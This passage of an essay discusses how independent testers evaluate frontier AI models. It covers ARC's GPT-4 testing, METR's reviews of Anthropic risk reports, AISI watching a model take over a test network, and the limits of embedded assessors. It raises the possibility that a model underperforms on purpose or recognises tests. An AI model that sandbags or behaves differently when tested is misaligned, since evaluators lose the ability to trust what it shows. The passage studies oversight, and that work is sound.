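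Defenders of close access reply that testers without it see too little. After testing GPT-4 before release, the Alignment Research Center said that it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's dangerous capabilities. METR's later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports used more internal evidence. One of them, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, lists five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material let METR evaluate Anthropic's argument, but Anthropic still supplied most of the evidence.

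A tester's distance from the developer is less of a problem when the claim is that a model can do something. AISI could watch Astra take over a network without seeing its training records, though it needed a version without safeguards, enough computing time and a cyber range that the model had not seen. An outside tester is in a much weaker position when a developer claims that a model cannot do something, or has never tried to. The tester may not know whether the model is underperforming, whether training taught it to recognise tests, or whether an employee has already seen the behaviour.

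Working closely with a company can lead outside assessors to share its errors, as well as create conflicts of interest. Assessors who use the company's tools, read its internal reviews and talk to its researchers every day may come to accept its view of which risks are worth checking. Their methods are then no longer independent, even though their institution is. They can partly guard against this by writing down their own questions before they see the company's analysis and by running some tests that its staff did not design.

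Small teams also have trouble making use of so much access. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and have little left for their own tests. Krell recommends that Anthropic embed more researchers as its models become more capable.
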